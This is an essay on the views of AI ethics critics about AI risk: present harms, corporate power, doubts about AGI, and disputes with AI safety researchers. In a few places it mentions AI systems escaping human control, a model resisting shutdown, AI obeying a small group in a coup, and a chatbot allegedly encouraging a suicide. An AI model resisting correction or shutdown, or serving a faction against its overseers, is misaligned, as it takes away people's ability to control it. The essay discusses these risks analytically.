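# What AI ethics critics believe about AI risk

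## Who the AI ethics critics are and what they believe

AI ethics critics are scholars and advocates who study the social harms of artificial intelligence and reject organising research and policy around the risk of human extinction. Four beliefs recur in their work. They believe that the harms AI already does to people should come first, and that these harms are mainly caused by the power of the companies behind it. They doubt that artificial general intelligence, which several of those companies pursue, is near or even a well-defined goal. They see talk of extinction as a distraction from present harms, or as advertising that makes the companies' products sound powerful.

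The best-known critics have different backgrounds. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after leaving Google. Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, studies the labour that goes into producing data for AI systems. Emily M. Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington. Meredith Whittaker spent over a decade at Google and is now president of Signal, the encrypted messaging service. She also co-founded the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, and still advises it.

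The critics' field, AI ethics, overlaps with AI safety, and the two names cause confusion. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes AI ethics as work on the down-to-earth risks of present-day technology, such as biased decisions, deepfakes, loss of privacy and AI's energy use. AI safety is the effort to prevent severe accidents, misuse or loss of control from highly capable AI. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Many safety researchers treat loss of control as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

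Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Much of the recent argument about it concerns large language models (LLMs), which developers train to predict text and now usually train further to follow instructions and use tools. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, runs on an LLM.

### From the Google departures to the letters of 2023

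Researchers who study bias in automated decisions gained two regular conferences in February 2018, when the conference now called FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society first met. At FAccT in 2021, Bender, Gebru and colleagues presented *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which describes a language model as a system that recombines word sequences by probability without reference to meaning. The paper was already famous by then. The press coverage that Bender lists on the University of Washington's *Stochastic Parrots* page begins in December 2020, and the early headlines are about Gebru's job.

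Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team. The company fired her in 2020 for refusing to withdraw the paper, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*; Google maintained that she had resigned. In February 2021 it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who co-led the team and co-wrote the paper. Whittaker had left in 2019, after she helped lead staff protests against the company's work for the US military and against alleged sexual harassment at work. She said that Google had retaliated against her and forced her to give up her AI ethics work. Google denied this, according to TIME's *Meredith Whittaker*.

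Whittaker concludes from these episodes that warnings from inside a company achieve little unless the people who give them are safe from punishment. Three disputed departures from one firm are weak evidence about a whole industry, but they help explain why critics who once worked at a large AI company put so little trust in such companies' promises about ethics.

AI ethics critics' quarrel with AI safety reached a wide public in 2023. On 28 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter whose signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories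 could not arrange a pause quickly, according to the text in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). More than 30,000 people eventually signed, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024).

The letter cited *Stochastic Parrots* in support, but Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who wrote the paper, objected. Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she added. On 31 March the four published a joint reply through DAIR (2023). They accused the signatories of ignoring worker exploitation, data theft, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands, all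 of which were already happening. They also rejected the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" because, they argued, such language leads people to blame a machine for what its builders have done.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI who had just left Google to warn about the technology. The critics found the list of names itself suspicious. The heads of the companies with the most to gain from AI were warning that it might end the world, and within weeks executives from such companies were at the White House, agreeing to unenforceable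 commitments.

### The four commitments

A present harm is an injury, unfair treatment or loss that AI systems or their production already cause to identifiable people. Gebru and her co-authors put such harms first. In their reply to the pause letter, they also attack longtermism, the view that effects on people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. They say it "ignores the actual harms resulting from the deployment of AI systems today". The people they have in mind include migrants at automated borders, gig workers, artists whose work companies have taken without payment, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of generative systems. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender add wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software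 that manages staff. Few safety researchers would dispute any of these harms. Hinton, whom Häggström quotes, thinks that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently", but he differs from the critics in ranking the replacement of humanity by smarter machines as the more serious threat. Whittaker would also dispute his vocabulary, since present harms can be existential too for the people they hurt most.

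The critics' commitment about corporate power concerns causes. In AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) write that AI is "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". Around 2012, they argue, researchers found that they could get much better results from existing methods by adding data and computing power. A handful of firms already controlled both, along with the means of selling the results, so this approach suited those firms and strengthened them. Whittaker, who was at Google at about that time, had noticed the dependence on big companies' resources. In the AI Now interview *Open Source*, ahead of the India AI summit of 2026, she argued that freely downloadable models do not end it, because they still need vast data, labour and infrastructure. On this view, the question to ask is whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good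 for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful. Brennan and colleagues say that their case stands whether or not the technology works well, so a reader could accept everything the critics say about corporate power while thinking them quite wrong about what AI can do.

The critics doubt both that AGI has a clear meaning and that it is close. Hanna and Bender titled a June 2025 essay *The Myth of AGI*, and had earlier written of "the fantasy of all-powerful machines possibly going rogue". *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter of AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, makes the case more fully. It describes AGI as a milestone "so abstract and absolute that it gains default priority over other means", and sets the image of a data centre full of geniuses, from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, beside an agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can make $100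 billion in profits. It also questions how close AGI is, citing an early 2025 survey in which 76 percent of nearly five hundred AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. A sufficiently capable new model could refute the doubt about closeness, but not the objection that the goal has no fixed meaning. Bender extends that objection to the broader term "AI", saying in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) that what companies call AI "does not refer to a coherent set of technologies".

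Critics often make two accusations together about talk of extinction: that it distracts from other problems and that it advertises AI. Hanna and Bender think that company laboratories use speculative reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and Whittaker told Fast Company that Hinton's alarm drew attention away from the few corporations that decide what AI does and whom it serves. The second accusation is that the warnings help sell AI, because a product that might destroy the world must be very powerful, and investors and customers pay for power. When the BBC asked Bender in 2026 about AI companies' warnings, she called them "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", a remark repeated in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Either accusation can be true without the other, since a sincere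 warning may still draw attention from other problems, and a cynical one may sell a product without distracting regulators. Even if both are true, the risk could still be real, and critics need their doubts about AGI to argue otherwise.

### A contrast of two camps, and its faults

Not everyone in AI ethics shares these critics' views. A researcher can measure bias in hiring software without having an opinion on AGI, and many people work on both present harms and catastrophic risk. Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mainly on the safety side, calls the difference between AI ethics and AI safety "mostly one of emphasis" and notes that work in the two fields has overlapped most visibly in the study of language models.

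Observers tend to describe AI ethics and AI safety as two hostile camps. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, when he joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety, reported that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström set out to write about a symmetrical feud, but found that calls for the other side to stop speaking came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. The safety researchers he spoke to almost never complained about the ethicists' actual work, only about being told to be quiet. He relies on his own conversations and reading rather than a systematic count, and he is not neutral in the dispute. Bristow and colleagues record slights in the other direction, such as safety advocates dismissing the critics' concerns as "pet issues" or as arguments about status. This is not quite the same as telling the critics to be quiet, but they could understandably feel little difference.

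Bristow and colleagues call the division of AI's critics into two camps a false binary. In the caricature, one camp cares about near-term social harms, locates the root of the problem in society and thinks the excitement about AI is unjustified, while the other cares about long-term extinction risk, considers the problem technical and thinks the excitement is justified. Bristow and colleagues dispute nearly every part of this description. They argue that bias and inequality will outlast the near term, and that an AI system that escapes control might do serious damage within ten years. They also argue that longtermism is itself an ethical position, and that being arrested because of a faulty face match is a safety problem.

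They acknowledge that real differences exist. Arguably the deepest is about rogue AI. Safety researchers generally expect that developers will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that no one can control. The critics think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future, and that it may not be possible at all. This looks like a crux, a belief that would change a person's wider view if it changed. Someone who came to think loss of control likely would have to reconsider how urgent the matter is, where money should go, and whether the people who sound the alarm do so in good faith. Even if the two groups agreed on the odds, they would still differ over whom to prioritise. Bristow and colleagues read safety research as leaning towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the critics give priority to those who already carry the heaviest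 burdens.

Between these poles, people hold combinations of opinions that fit neither label. Someone's view on whether the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic doesn't determine their view on whether companies profit from fear of extinction, or on whether powerful models should be free for anyone to download. The critics also disagree with each other on some of these questions. Häggström adds a group that the contrast leaves out, the accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster and have little patience with either field.

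Even in their March 2023 response to the pause letter, Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell agreed with a number of its recommendations, including tools for telling synthetic media from real, which they had proposed in *Stochastic Parrots* two years before. They also agreed with the signatories that "unelected tech leaders" should not make decisions about AI, and added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should not make them either.

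## Present harms as the measure of AI risk

AI ethics critics judge how dangerous an AI system is mainly by the harm it has already done to people, and researchers in their field have classified these harms. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby and colleagues (2022) sorted them into five types, which *Back to the Communities* (2025) later applied to image generators. Allocative harm occurs when a system influences who gets a resource or an opportunity, such as a benefit or a job, and systematically excludes some people. Representational harm is the demeaning portrayal or erasure of a group. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a product works worse for some people than for others, and *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) counts the extra effort those people must make as part of the harm. Interpersonal harm damages relations between people, for example when managers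 use a system to surveil workers. Harms to the social system include growing inequality and instability.

Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that the types overlap, since harms often occur together and do not always fit a single type. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) draw attention to harms across all five types that people suffer because a product does not work.

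### The documented cases

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. For women with the darkest skin, two of the programs were wrong more than 46 percent of the time, according to MIT News, which is close to the rate expected from guessing. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80 percent of the faces in one standard test collection and 86 percent in another, which could easily hide such a gap, so the researchers assembled a balanced collection. All three companies released new versions within seven months. In a retest in August 2018, their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon's program, which was not in the first test, misclassified 31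 percent of these women.

How much harm the defect documented in *Gender Shades* does depends on what people use the software for. Police use related software to identify suspects, and Raji and colleagues cite the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongfully arrested after a false match. They also describe a 2018 test in which the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's software, at its default setting, to compare members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that police should require a confidence of 95 or 99 percent, although its own marketing had used 80 or 85 percent.

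*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 study of US health care by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, explains better than any of these how a disparity arises. Hospitals and insurers use commercial software to pick patients with complex needs for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. The researchers obtained one product's inputs and scores, which outsiders rarely get to see, along with the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The product predicted what each patient would cost in the coming year and treated cost as a measure of need. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because poverty and distrust keep people from getting care. The product therefore gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients, although its makers had left out race.

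Obermeyer and colleagues tested the scores for calibration. A score R is calibrated for an outcome Y if patients with the same score can expect the same outcome whatever their race:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

At a given score, Black and White patients had roughly the same costs, but Black patients were sicker. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment for extra help, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving that help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 percent. This evidence is unusually good, though the 84 percent figure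 comes from a test on stored data, not from hospitals using the new version.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did far more damage, though software played a smaller part in it. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefits. Its developers had compared correct and incorrect past applications, and the model added points for several dozen risk factors, including lack of Dutch citizenship. The authority suspended payments to people with high scores while an official reviewed their files, but the official could not see why their scores were high. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls this racial profiling. The government answered that taking account of citizenship was not the same as using nationality as a risk factor, a distinction that Amnesty rejects.

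Families were ruined mostly by how officials treated them next. The authority could demand back all the benefits a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature. If it had labelled parents as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, it assumed bad intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let them pay in instalments. The fraud detection also had to pay for itself out of the money it recovered. None of this required a model, and IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid* dates the false accusations to 2005, eight years before there was one. Amnesty itself describes the model as a "small but important" part of the scandal.

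The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. By March 2026, 69,000 people had applied for redress, and the state had recognised over 43,000 of them as victims and paid them more than €40,000 on average (Rijksoverheid, *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes*, 2026). In June the newspaper NRC, relying on seven insiders and internal documents, reported that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents had not really been victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). If that is right, nearly half of those recognised were not victims, and the number of people harmed is unsettled even in the most famous case in this literature.

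Other benefit systems have done similar damage, some of them without any machine learning. Raji and colleagues report that Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged over 20,000 cases of unemployment fraud. Brian Russell, one of those accused, went bankrupt and waited two years for the state to clear him. In Idaho, officials cut disabled people's Medicaid allowances using a formula built on past records, though its developers had discarded two-thirds of them as faulty. Australia's Robodebt scheme, in the second half of the 2010s, used only simple averaging. It spread people's yearly income evenly across fortnights and billed them for the difference from what they had reported.

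Whether the software learned from data or applied a fixed rule hardly matters to someone who has lost a home, and critics have good reason to study both. But the difference affects what each case can prove. Robodebt applied a fixed rule, so it is evidence about governments that automate accusations and very little evidence about the risks of more capable AI.

### Harms that are still accumulating

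Welfare offices have continued to use such systems, and some of the newer ones clearly involve machine learning. In 2017 Rotterdam began using a model, built by the consulting firm Accenture, to score everyone on welfare for fraud risk. It learned from past investigations and used attributes such as age, gender and command of Dutch, according to 1619 Education. Lighthouse Reports (2023) asked dozens of cities for the code behind their systems, and only Rotterdam agreed, so it is hard to know how typical this model is. Fortune (2024) reported Amnesty's finding that 90 percent of the cases Danish officials opened because of one algorithm were not fraud. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often officials are wrong when they choose cases without the algorithm, but the people in those cases were still investigated when they had done nothing wrong.

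In July 2024 the Dutch data protection authority warned that "very little has changed" since the childcare scandal, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). Public bodies can now use a test to check themselves for discrimination. IamExpat reports that the interior minister has decided to keep it voluntary.

The critics have also turned to chatbots and workplace surveillance. In 2025 and 2026 Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter by Bender, Hanna and their colleagues, covered the harms of intimacy with chatbots, OpenAI's interest in health data, Amazon's monitoring of its delivery drivers, and the use of AI to process emergency calls in Seattle. The evidence for the newer harms is uneven. Sexualised deepfakes are easy to document because the image is itself the injury, but it is much harder to show that a chatbot caused a death.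 In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Chat logs can show what ChatGPT wrote to him, but not whether he would have lived without it. The issue about Seattle raises the question of whether a language model will decide who needs an ambulance. This worry is about the future, but it is based on how such products have failed before.

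### Whether the product works

Raji and colleagues argue that debate about AI usually overlooks whether the products work, which should be a buyer's first question. In their view, people who fear that AI will manipulate voters or escape human control assume that it does what its sellers claim. They borrow the word "criti-hype" for this kind of criticism, which relies on the hype it attacks. They find the same assumption in AI ethics. Auditors of hiring software, for example, check whether it selects enough people from protected groups, but rarely whether it can tell who would be good at the job. Raji and colleagues argue that society needs to weigh a product's benefits against its harms only if the product works, and that products that don't work should not be on the market. They apply the same reasoning to loss of control, writing that for AI to be dangerous because it works too well, "it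 is a necessary precondition that it works at all".

They support this with 283 cases from 2012 to 2021, drawn from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies. Some products were meant to do something impossible, such as detect criminality in a face. Some were badly engineered, some failed when people used them in ways the designers had not expected, and sellers misrepresented others. In a British case from 2015, a testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had paid someone else to sit their English exam, and classified 58 percent of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office started cancelling visas, although it could not check the method. Experts later estimated the error rate at between 1 and 30 percent.

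These cases show that failure is common enough to matter, but not how common it is, because Raji and colleagues selected cases in which the technology had failed. They were also writing before ChatGPT, and a tenant-screening tool that confuses two people with the same name is no evidence of what the best language models can do. The argument has nevertheless reached readers outside AI ethics. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduces a taxonomy of AI functionality failures in its chapter on malfunctions, and warns that some faults in general-purpose AI may appear only in real use.

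The health-care study poses a harder problem for them, because the software in it worked. It predicted costs accurately for both races, and the harm came from choosing cost as the thing to predict. Raji and colleagues could call this a design failure, and they admit that they have no exact definition of functionality. But safety researchers would recognise it as a misspecified objective, which means that a system competently pursues a goal that isn't what people wanted. That is one of the fears that Raji and colleagues dismiss as extremely premature. The software didn't threaten anyone's control, and the manufacturer could change its target, but the case evidently shows that a system can do harm because it is good at its task.

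### From documented to first

None of this yet explains why present harms should come first. For that the critics need a further argument, and Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, set it out most fully. They are AI researchers who stand outside both camps, and one of them is a vice president at Google. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems already harm people, and researchers have documented how.
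2. Extinction caused by a superintelligent AI is possible but extremely unlikely, since it depends on things that do not exist, such as a fully automated economy.
3. Money and attention are finite, so making extinction a global priority takes some of both away from documented harms.
4. If the danger grew, people would see it coming, because every major step towards it would be a "checkpoint" at which they could intervene.
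5. Documented harms should therefore have priority.

The cases above are ample evidence that AI already does harm. The claim about finite attention is plausible. Richards and colleagues note, for example, that limits on the open release of models might help prevent an uncontrollable AI but could also hinder transparency and help monopolies. They object only to ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and do not want research on it to stop.

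A new virus has no victims to document before it infects anyone, and neither does a reactor that has not yet had an accident. A government that ranked dangers by documented injury would not build a containment dome until after a meltdown. Richards and colleagues accept that pandemics and nuclear war deserve priority, so they can't be requiring documented victims. They could reply that past plagues and the physics of a reactor core at least document the mechanism, while nobody has seen an AI system escape control and kill on a large scale. This is a fair reply, but it treats documentation as evidence about probability, so the argument then depends on the claim that extinction from AI is extremely unlikely. They also compare extinction from AI with an asteroid strike, on which governments spend little. Astronomers can estimate from craters and orbits how rarely large asteroids hit the Earth.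 There is no such record for AI, and many safety researchers put the odds much higher.

With checkpoints, waiting does little harm if warnings come early and people act on them. The critics' own best-known case gives reason to doubt that people will act. Amnesty records that four Dutch advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble, and that those responsible took years to acknowledge how bad things were. Officials later ignored internal warnings about the compensation scheme too, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026).

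The critics' best answer is that a state that cannot stop its own tax office from ruining families is unlikely to stop something more powerful. Inspectors with access to the systems, a working right of appeal and a duty to prove that a product works would help people now, and a government would need much the same measures to notice and act on a worse danger. On this view, present harms come first because dealing with them builds the institutions needed to deal with other dangers. People whom a system has already wronged also have a claim to redress that doesn't depend on any forecast, although how to weigh their claim against the interests of future people is a question of values.

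This answer holds to the extent that work on present harms and work on future risks overlap. Richards and colleagues think they overlap a good deal, and suggest that teaching people to resist manipulation by today's AI is also the most practical way to prepare them for manipulation by more capable AI. But an audit that finds bias in a welfare model would not show whether another model could resist being shut down. Someone would have to design a test for that before anyone was harmed, and fund it from the same limited budget.

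## Corporate power as the cause of AI harm

Many AI ethics critics believe that harms as different as wrongful arrests and badly paid image-labelling jobs have the same cause, which is that a few companies decide what kind of AI to build and the people who bear the consequences have almost no say. The AI Now Institute makes the fullest case for this in *Artificial Power*, which starts with what the companies own and argues that this leads to the harm.

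### From data centres to legislation

Large models need computing power, data and a way to reach customers, and the biggest technology companies have plenty of all three. In 2023 it seemed that newcomers such as OpenAI and Anthropic might displace them. Two years later, AI Now found OpenAI relying on Microsoft's backing and Anthropic on Amazon's and Google's. When the US Department of Justice asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it. AI Now takes the offer as a sign that even the most famous newcomer lacked its own way of reaching users. The big companies' dominance is the best-documented part of the argument, since investments and court cases leave public records. The evidence shows a concentrated industry but not a monopoly, because the companies AI Now names also compete with one another.

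According to AI Now, the same companies influence what researchers study, partly because their laboratories dominate the main machine-learning conferences. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, had urged the field to look beyond ever larger language models, and the dispute over that paper ended with Gebru's departure from Google. Within about a week, 1,604 Google employees and 2,658 outside supporters had condemned "unprecedented research censorship", according to The New Republic's *Who Gets a Say in Our Dystopian Tech Future?*

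*Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article by Bender (2026), cites a survey that suggests computer-vision research has shifted toward surveillance. Kalluri and colleagues studied papers from 1990 to 2021 and related patents, 88 percent of which involved data about people. In the 1990s, about as many papers fed into patents that enable surveillance as fed only into other patents. By the 2010s, the first group had grown fivefold and the second had hardly changed. Governments buy surveillance technology too, so these counts don't show that companies steered the research. Whittaker connects surveillance to companies more directly, arguing at TechCrunch Disrupt in 2023 that AI extends the business of collecting personal data for advertising. A camera that guesses at someone's mood or character creates new data about them, whether or not the guess is right, and the customers are employers,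 governments and border agencies.

Companies can also pass on some of their costs. AI Now points to tax exemptions for data centres, worth billions of dollars in total, and to the higher energy bills the public may face. In *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender and her co-authors argued that the communities least likely to benefit from large models were also the most likely to suffer from the environmental damage. Gebru thinks AI data centres aren't really necessary (Duran, 2026, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*). It is harder to establish how much electricity and water AI uses. Bender cites an estimate that the world's data centres used 460 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, but this covers all their uses, not just AI, and some published figures for AI's water use were wrong.

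The last step in AI Now's argument concerns regulation. Sam Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential", but fifteen months later he was lobbying against what AI Now calls a minor safety provision. Industry lobbyists have also invoked a race with China to oppose a federal data protection law and a package of antitrust reforms. In *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender describes a smaller example, a presentation at which US Department of Homeland Security officials said they wanted to protect intellectual property. They meant the companies' model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, and specifically not the work of the people whose writing was used to train it.

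Lobbying evidently gives tech companies influence over the rules, but a government with its own aims can still overrule them. AI Now itself reports that US limits on chip exports closed off a huge market and left Nvidia and Oracle "deeply unhappy".

AI Now concludes that AI mostly strengthens whoever deploys it and leaves the people it is used to judge less secure and less able to object. On this view, most of the harm would remain if a company made its product more accurate but the same people stayed in charge, while the same product would do much less harm if different people controlled it. For example, a scheduling program can spare nurses from night shifts or cut their paid hours, depending on who sets its goal.

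Two of the critics' best-known cases only partly fit the claim that corporate power causes AI harm. The companies behind the face classifiers in *Gender Shades* and the American health-care software developed less biased versions without any change in who controlled them. Critics can fairly answer that the companies acted only after outsiders had tested their products, and that more accurate face recognition may make police surveillance more effective.

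### "AI" as a marketing term

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna make a related argument about the technology's name, and open by calling AI a con that enriches certain people, as El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026) reports. Much of their evidence concerns the workers behind supposedly automatic systems and products that cannot do what their sellers promise. They write for a general audience and argue from examples, so the book is better at showing how AI companies exaggerate than at measuring how often.

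According to Bender's encyclopedia article, John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" for a 1955 grant proposal, written with three colleagues, for a summer project at Dartmouth. He needed a label that would appeal to funders, cover a mixed set of problems and set the project apart from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. Bender argues that the label still serves these purposes. Companies apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, recommend films or generate text, and the success of one makes the others seem more credible. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) cites research in which people associated "artificial intelligence" with greater competence than "machine learning" or "decision support systems". Bender told El Español that talk of extinction also helps to sell the product (*Emily Bender, experta en IA*, 2026).

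The origin of a term doesn't settle whether it now refers to anything. Bender maintains that the systems sold as AI are all separate and purpose-built, even when they share components. That is true of a protein model and a chatbot, but a single language model can now translate, write code and answer questions, which once required separate programs. The warning to buyers still holds, because a hospital considering a chatbot for its patients learns nothing about it from the success of protein prediction.

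### Empire and the people who prepare the data

The journalist Karen Hao compares AI companies to colonial empires in *Empire of AI* (2025), her book about OpenAI. Bender summarises four parallels that Hao and other writers see: the companies impose their own way of understanding the world, extract natural resources, exploit labour and keep people under surveillance. Hao's evidence comes from reporting inside the industry and in places that supply its workers and resources. It can show in detail what happened to particular people, but not how typical their experiences are. The comparison is most convincing on labour. It also has obvious limits, since AI companies neither govern territory nor command armies.

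In a June 2026 interview with Gwendolyn Rak of IEEE Spectrum, five years after *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender calls labour the paper's biggest omission. In her lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (Bender, 2026), she listed the risks the paper had covered as environmental and financial costs, biased and poorly documented data, and text that misleads people or reproduces oppression, without mentioning the people who prepare the data.

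Bender and Hanna write in *The AI Con* that "AI is always people", meaning that AI products depend on human labor. In her encyclopedia article, Bender cites an industry estimate that data work accounts for about 80 percent of the effort of making a machine-learning product. Workers label images and text for training. Later they rate a model's answers, and developers use the ratings to adjust the model, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Other workers step in when a supposedly automatic service fails.

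The best-known evidence on pay comes from Kenya. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME in January 2023 that workers there took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling text that OpenAI used to make ChatGPT less toxic. Some of the text described child sexual abuse, murder and torture in detail, and workers told him it had traumatised them. OpenAI had agreed to pay their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour. Sama said workers could earn more than TIME reported, and that the rate also had to cover its other costs.

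The Data Workers' Inquiry is a research project in which data workers investigate their own workplaces. Its contributors include Mophat Okinyi, a Kenyan who had worked for Sama on the OpenAI contract, and Oskarina Fuentes, who describes the life of a data worker in Latin America. Bender cites both, along with academic research and Hao's book, as evidence of very low wages, insecure work and widespread wage theft. Hao has found that companies hiring data workers tend to recruit where the economy is in crisis, and that workers stay at their computers to claim the best-paid tasks before others do.

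Such accounts are good evidence of what the work is like, but the people who choose to document bad conditions may not be typical. Pay also varies widely. Mercor, a start-up that finds doctors, lawyers and physicists to label data, was valued at $10 billion by late 2025. As Bender points out, OpenAI advertised that more than 260 physicians had helped with ChatGPT Health, while most data workers remain anonymous.

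Defenders of the industry say that people take data work because their other options are worse. Critics answer that companies choose places where this is true. Whichever side is right about fair pay, data work is the critics' strongest example of corporate power causing harm. A company could double its data workers' pay and give them counselling without changing what the model can do, so the harm depends on who sets the terms of the work.

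### Harm without a dominant company

Harm from systems that public bodies build for themselves is harder to blame on corporate power. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme, no large AI company decided whom to accuse or how much money to demand.

AI Now argues that governments use AI to make cuts without admitting it, and that the industry encourages them. Its main example is the Department of Government Efficiency, which the Trump administration set up in 2025 to shrink the US government. This argument may well be right about recent American policy, but it doesn't explain the Dutch scandal, which began years before the tax authority had a risk model.

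Critics can correctly say that the Dutch officials had power over the families. AI Now writes that such systems concentrate power among "the deployers of the tech", which fits a tax office as well as it fits Google. But a claim about power in general is weaker than one about corporate power, because it doesn't explain what is special about AI companies. People in charge have always been able to harm people who cannot object, with or without computers. A working right of appeal might have helped the Dutch parents a great deal, while breaking up Google would not have helped them.

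Open-weight models raise the opposite problem, because their developers give up control. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model, and the developer cannot take the copies back. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which AI Now acknowledges performed about as well as leading American models at a far smaller scale. This complicated the critics' argument, which starts from companies' control over computing power.

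AI Now replies that cheaper models will increase demand for AI, and that the largest companies are best placed to meet it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted similar growth in demand after DeepSeek's announcement. Improving the most advanced models still takes enormous resources. These are reasonable points about the market, but they barely address what someone might do with a downloaded model. A fraudster who runs one at home needs no company's permission, and the damage depends heavily on the model's capabilities. Critics could point out that DeepSeek chose to release its model. That puts responsibility on the company, but the harm would come from its decision to give power away.

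A policy that spreads power can make misuse harder to stop. Richards and colleagues warned of the reverse, that limits on open release could help monopolies.

### Whether power is the root cause

Many safety researchers also fear concentrated power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize control of a country. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed soldiers and officials who could refuse to cooperate. AI systems that replaced these people and obeyed only a few leaders would remove that check. The group could come from within a company developing the systems.

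This concern overlaps with the critics', but it depends on capabilities that many of them doubt will arrive, and it can lead to opposite conclusions. AI Now notes that Dario Amodei treats the danger of authoritarian governments gaining military dominance through AI as a reason to speed up American development. AI Now thinks this kind of argument strengthens the companies that need restraining, and that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. A safety researcher who wants every company to slow down could agree with much of that criticism.

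If corporate power is the root cause of AI harm, most of the danger would be gone once a democratic government took over the leading AI laboratories, opened them to inspection and paid every data worker well. Many safety researchers would still expect loss of control to be a serious risk, because they think nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable system reliably do what its operators want, and public ownership wouldn't solve that problem. They would still have reason to care who was in charge, since a company racing its rivals may skip tests that a public laboratory would run. Corporate power would then be one cause among several, and its importance would depend partly on whether the technical problem is as hard as they believe.

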